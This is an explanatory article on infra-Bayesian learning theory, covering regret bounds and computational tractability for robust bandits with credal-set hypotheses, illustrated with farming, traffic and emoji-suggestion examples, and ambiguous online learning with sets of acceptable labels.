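An infra-Bayesian agent can start with several laws, each describing part of its environment, and learn which of them hold. Kosoy and two co-authors have since worked out how much reward the agent loses in the process and how much computing time it needs. They began with a simple setting in which no act changes what the agent can do later.

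### Regret against a guaranteed value

In a *bandit* problem, named after slot machines, an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and collects a reward. Usually each arm has one fixed but unknown distribution of rewards. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, replaces that distribution with a credal set, and later papers call the result a *robust bandit*. The designer lists hypotheses, each of which assigns a credal set of outcome distributions to every arm. One of them, h\*, is true. In each round:

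1. The agent picks an arm x.
2. Nature picks any distribution in h\*(x), and may take into account the arm and everything that has happened so far.
3. The agent sees an outcome y from this distribution and receives the reward r(x, y).

An agent that knew h\*, but not what Nature would do, could guarantee an average reward per round of

$$V^*=\max_x\ \min_{P\in h^*(x)}E_P[r(x,y)].$$

*Regret* here means the shortfall from this value over T rounds:

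$$R_T=T\,V^*-E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(x_t,y_t)\Big].$$

If regret grows more slowly than T whatever Nature does, the agent's average reward eventually reaches V\* or more.

The farmer with two laws faces a problem of this kind. Each year the farmer plants crop A or crop B and then sees the weather. Nature may pick a new probability p of a dry year every time, within the range the true law allows.

| True law | Guarantee of A | Guarantee of B | V\* |
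|---|---|---|---|
| p between 0 and 0.3 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| p between 0.4 and 0.7 | 3 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The farmer can plant A until the weather rules out the first law, and then plant B. If the second law is true, each year of A costs at most 0.6. If p is 0.7, twenty years are usually enough, because the chance of nine or fewer wet years is 95%, compared with at most 1.7% under the first law. If p is nearer 0.4, the evidence takes longer to build up, but A then pays more than 3.6, so the delay costs nothing. A farmer with a longer horizon needs a longer test, since a mistaken switch to B could cost 5 a year, but the test only has to grow with the logarithm of T.

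A more familiar standard is regret against the best arm in hindsight. Suppose the second law is true and p is 0.4 every year. A farmer who always plants B has no regret against V\*, but earns 2.4 a year less than A would have earned. Standard algorithms for *adversarial* bandits, such as Exp3, would earn close to the 6 a year that A earns. The best arm in hindsight always earns at least V\*, so these algorithms have a stronger guarantee, and a designer with only a few arms should prefer it.

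The weaker standard is useful where the stronger one cannot be met. With infinitely many arms, adversarial algorithms require the reward to vary in a regular way from one arm to the next. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, cite a family of multi-step problems in which regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with the number of steps.

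A designer can recover part of the difference by adding sharper hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy point out that several hypotheses may be true at once, and that an agent with low regret under all of them earns about as much as the best guarantee from any true hypothesis, or more. If the farmer adds the hypothesis that p always lies between 0.35 and 0.45, crop A guarantees 5.5 under that hypothesis. The hypothesis is true when p stays at 0.4, so an agent with low regret must average about 5.5 or more.

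### Equations with unknown coefficients

Kosoy's main theorem allows infinitely many arms. In one example, a city sets the timing of its traffic lights every day to keep drivers from waiting. People in one neighbourhood drive to the beach or the cinema, depending on the weather, the films and the lights. The designer assumes only that the expected total number of these trips and the expected traffic on a road crossing both routes stay the same every day. The agent knows neither value. Drivers may suddenly switch destination when one light becomes slightly longer, so an adversarial algorithm that relies on regularity doesn't apply.

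In general, each hypothesis in this class restricts only the expected outcome, and does so through linear equations. The algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data, selects the one with the highest guaranteed value, and plays its best arm until the results narrow the set. Up to logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't grow with T, its regret is at most proportional to

$$\frac{R\,d^2\,w^{5/6}}{s}\,\sqrt{T},$$

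where d is the number of dimensions of the hypothesis class, w is the number of independent equations, and R depends on how the equations are scaled. The shortfall per round therefore halves when T quadruples. The number of arms doesn't appear, because the algorithm only ever plays arms that are best under some hypothesis.

The number s measures *transversality*, or how cleanly the equations cut through the set of possible outcomes. Suppose that set is a disc of radius 1 and the equations define a straight line across it, so that Nature may choose any point on the segment inside the disc. If the line passes through the centre, the segment extends 1 in each direction from its midpoint, and shifting the line by 0.01 shortens each half by only 0.00005. If the line lies 0.99 from the centre, the segment extends only 0.14 in each direction, and shifting the line outwards by 0.01 shrinks the segment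 to a point. When the line is nearly tangent to the disc, a small error in its position can therefore cause a large error in what Nature can do. Formally, s is the smallest value, over points on the line outside the disc, of the distance to the disc divided by the distance to the segment. It equals 1 for the first line and 0.14 for the second.

Kosoy proves that any bound of this kind must depend on s. The same construction shows that hypotheses stated as inequalities can be much harder to learn. In one family, where the arms form a sphere in 21 dimensions, regret must grow at least as fast as T^0.9, and the exponent approaches 1 as the dimension rises. The theorem covers "beach and cinema trips add up to a constant on average" but not "there are at least this many trips on average". This limits its use, because people often express partial knowledge as a range, as the agronomists did.

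The equations must also hold in every round, not just over the long run. A public holiday on which everybody stayed at home would violate the traffic model, and the theorem does not cover an agent whose hypotheses are all false on such days.

### From single choices to whole policies

Appel and Kosoy let an act be a policy for a whole episode, with everything that happens in the episode as its outcome. They measure the difficulty of a set of hypotheses by adapting the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which Dylan Foster and colleagues had introduced for ordinary models in 2021. Let M̄(a) be the agent's current estimate of the outcome distribution after act a, and f(a) the expected reward under that estimate. For a hypothesis M, let V_M be the value it guarantees. The coefficient is

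$$\min_p\ \max_\mu\Big\{E_{\mu,p}\big[V_M-f(a)\big]\;:\;E_{\mu,p}\big[D^2(\bar M(a)\to M(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\},$$

where p gives the probabilities with which the agent picks its acts, and μ puts weights on the hypotheses that add up to at most one. D is the distance from the estimate to the nearest member of the credal set M(a), by a standard measure called the Hellinger distance. It is zero whenever the estimate lies inside the set, since Nature could then have produced it.

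The coefficient measures how much an agent can lose, even with the best choice of acts, when the true hypothesis is one that its observations barely distinguish from its estimate. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε, and estimation errors add up slowly enough, some algorithm keeps regret below a power of T with an exponent less than 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no algorithm can achieve such a bound.

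With credal sets, an estimate can be consistent with the true hypothesis and still be too optimistic. Suppose the true hypothesis is that an arm's average reward is at least 0.7, and the arm always gives 0.8. An agent that keeps predicting 0.9 never contradicts the hypothesis but always overestimates the reward. Appel and Kosoy therefore limit inaccuracy and optimism separately, with a method that works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits when the agent's estimate falls outside that hypothesis's credal set, and one pessimistic bettor profits when the estimated reward is too high. The method sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant. No bettor's wealth can exceed this total, which limits both kinds of error.

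For linear robust bandits, this approach reduces the dependence on the dimension from d² to d. It also covers robust Markov decision processes that the agent must learn while acting in them. With H steps per episode, S states, A actions and T episodes, regret grows no faster than about

$$H\sqrt{S^3A\,T}.$$

The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3), where T is the number of episodes. The new bound improves on it only when T exceeds S⁷A, after adjusting for the difference in how the two results scale rewards and ignoring constants and logarithms. With S = 10 states and A = 4 actions, that is 40 million episodes.

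For each process there is a simpler hypothesis that recommends one action in each state and sets a lower bound on the sum of that action's reward and a value for the next state. An agent with low regret under the simpler hypothesis also has low regret under the full one, so the proof doesn't require the agent to learn the whole process. These lower bounds are inequalities, so inequalities aren't always an obstacle when there are finitely many states and actions.

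### What the designer must still get right

These theorems weaken the realizability assumption. The designer no longer has to list the true environment, but at least one hypothesis on the list must still be true of it. The designer could always meet this requirement by adding a hypothesis that allows anything to happen, but that hypothesis would guarantee only the worst possible reward. A useful hypothesis must be true and also specific enough to guarantee a better reward.

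Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, explain why partial hypotheses matter when several agents are learning. Suppose two players each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may fall outside it, in which case the players' assumptions can't both be correct. The *grain of truth* problem is to find a natural class that avoids this. With a partial hypothesis, a player doesn't have to describe the other's strategy in full.

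The theorems also assume that exploring can do only limited harm. Choosing a bad arm loses at most one round's range of rewards, and trying a bad policy wastes one episode, after which the agent starts afresh. Neither result covers an agent that could ruin all its future rounds with a single experiment.

### A learner that runs in polynomial time

The 2024 and 2025 papers put no limit on how long their algorithms take to compute. Kosoy and Pathak found a case with an efficient algorithm. The arms fill a ball, the outcomes fill another, and the reward is linear in both. Each hypothesis says that the expected outcome y of arm x satisfies

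$$Cy+Bx+d=0.$$

The agent knows both balls, the reward function, the number of rounds and a lower limit on s, but not B, C or d.

Write 1, x and y one after another as a single long vector. The vectors that satisfy the equations form a flat subspace. The agent represents its knowledge of this subspace as an ellipsoid, which starts small and grows:

1. For each arm, find the outcomes whose long vector lies inside the ellipsoid. If some arm has none, play it. Otherwise, play the arm with the highest worst-case reward over these outcomes.
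2. Play that arm for n rounds and average the outcomes.
3. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, enlarge the ellipsoid to include it.

An ellipsoid that is too small leaves out some of what Nature can do, so it overstates what an arm guarantees. The agent is therefore optimistic about which hypothesis holds and pessimistic about what Nature will do under that hypothesis. If the average outcome over n rounds falls inside the ellipsoid, the arm's average reward is at least the worst case that the agent calculated, which is at least V\* minus an error of about 1/√n. If the average outcome falls outside, the agent may have lost a lot in those rounds, but the ellipsoid's volume grows by at least a constant factor, and this can happen only about log n times. With n near T^(2/3), total regret is also about T^(2/3). The agent may never learn the whole subspace, but it misses only directions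 that Nature hasn't used.

A second algorithm replaces the ellipsoid's sharp edge with a price, much as Hansen and Sargent's penalty replaces a sharp set of priors. It scores each arm by

$$\min_y\,\{r(x,y)+\lambda\,q(x,y)\},$$

where q is 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid and larger outside. Instead of waiting for n rounds, the agent stops as soon as the outcomes stray too far. With λ near √T, regret is about √T. No algorithm can improve on that rate except by logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case. For a million rounds, the two rates are 10,000 and 1,000, before constants and logarithms. Kosoy and Pathak proved the first bound mostly themselves, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved it to the second when they gave it their notes.

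Choosing the arm is the difficult step because the agent must maximise a minimum. Duality turns the inner minimum into a maximum, which leaves one maximisation with a fixed number of quadratic constraints, and an existing method solves such problems in polynomial time. The method suits balls because a ball needs only one quadratic constraint in any number of dimensions, while a shape with flat faces needs one per face.

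### Small changes that make learning intractable

Other shapes quickly cause trouble. In the table, a *simplex* is a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent, and a *polytope* is any shape with flat faces, such as a cube.

| Arms | Outcomes | Does C depend on the arm? | Efficient learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | No | Yes |
| Simplex | Ball | No | Yes |
| Ball | Simplex | No | No |
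| Polytope | Ball | No | No |
| Ball | Ball | Yes | No |

"No" means that an efficient learner for every problem of that kind would give an efficient randomised algorithm for every problem in NP, which few computer scientists expect. The third row is the most damaging because the probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes form a simplex, so this shape arises whenever the agent observes which of several things happened. A simplex of arms is easy because only its corners matter, and Exp3 can handle those, but a cube in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, too many to try one by one.

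In all three hard cases, finding the best arm is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. For the cube, the proof uses the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. An arm gives every point a number between −1 and 1. For each link, the equations fix one coordinate of the outcome in proportion to the difference between the numbers at its two ends. Nature controls the one remaining coordinate, which is the reward, but the outcome must stay in the ball, so Nature can't make the reward as low when the fixed coordinates are large. The best arm therefore gives every point either −1 or 1, and these numbers show which group each point belongs to in the best division.

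An efficient learner would also solve this planning problem. A planner could simulate Nature's worst responses, let the learner play against them, and pick one of the rounds at random. If regret is low, the arm the learner played in that round is probably close to the best.

Learning can be computationally hard even when planning is easy. Suppose each arm is a group of k points in a network, and its reward is the share of pairs in the group that are linked. Under each hypothesis, all the pairs in one particular group of k points are linked, and Nature chooses the other links. An agent that knows the hypothesis can pick that group and earn 1. If Nature shows the same network every round and it contains a fully linked group of k points, then some hypothesis that guarantees 1 is true, so an agent with low regret must find such a group. This is the clique problem, which is NP-hard. The agent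 sees the entire network after one round, so more data can't help.

These are worst-case results, and a particular traffic system may be easy to plan for. But they mean a designer can't rely on a general-purpose learner for partial hypotheses, even one with good regret guarantees.

### Predictions with several acceptable answers

Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studies prediction without probabilities or rewards. Each hypothesis assigns a set of possible labels to every case. In one example, a messaging app learns which emojis to offer in a given conversation. The agent also predicts a set. Its prediction α for case x is correct if the label y that then appears satisfies

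$$y\in\alpha\subseteq h^*(x).$$

The agent is *overconfident* if it leaves out the label that appears and *underconfident* if it includes a label that the true hypothesis rules out. It may never find out that it was underconfident.

In ordinary online learning, where each case has one correct label, an ideal learner's worst-case number of mistakes over N rounds either stays below a constant or grows in proportion to N. Kosoy proves that sets of labels allow a third possibility, growth as √N up to logarithmic factors.

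Suppose the app can offer a thumbs-up, a heart or both, and exactly one user would never send a heart. Over 10,000 messages, the app could offer each user both until that user has sent 100 thumbs-ups and no hearts, and then offer only the thumbs-up unless that user sends a heart. It makes at most 100 underconfident predictions, all for the one unusual user. It also makes at most one overconfident prediction for each of the other users who reach 100 thumbs-ups, and there can't be more than 100 of them, so it makes at most 200 mistakes in total. If there is no limit on the number of users, Kosoy's theorem implies that every deterministic method makes at least 100 mistakes in the worst case.

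The theorem assumes that there are finitely many labels and that the true hypothesis is in the class. It therefore doesn't cover occasional exceptions, such as a user who sends an emoji that makes no sense in context, and Kosoy reports that the usual methods for dropping the second assumption don't seem to work here. In *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026) drop that assumption for a related problem, where the learner must give one acceptable answer instead of a set, as a language model does when it completes a prompt. They find that regret can stay constant, grow more slowly than the number of rounds, or grow in proportion to it, depending on which of three kinds of feedback the learner receives.
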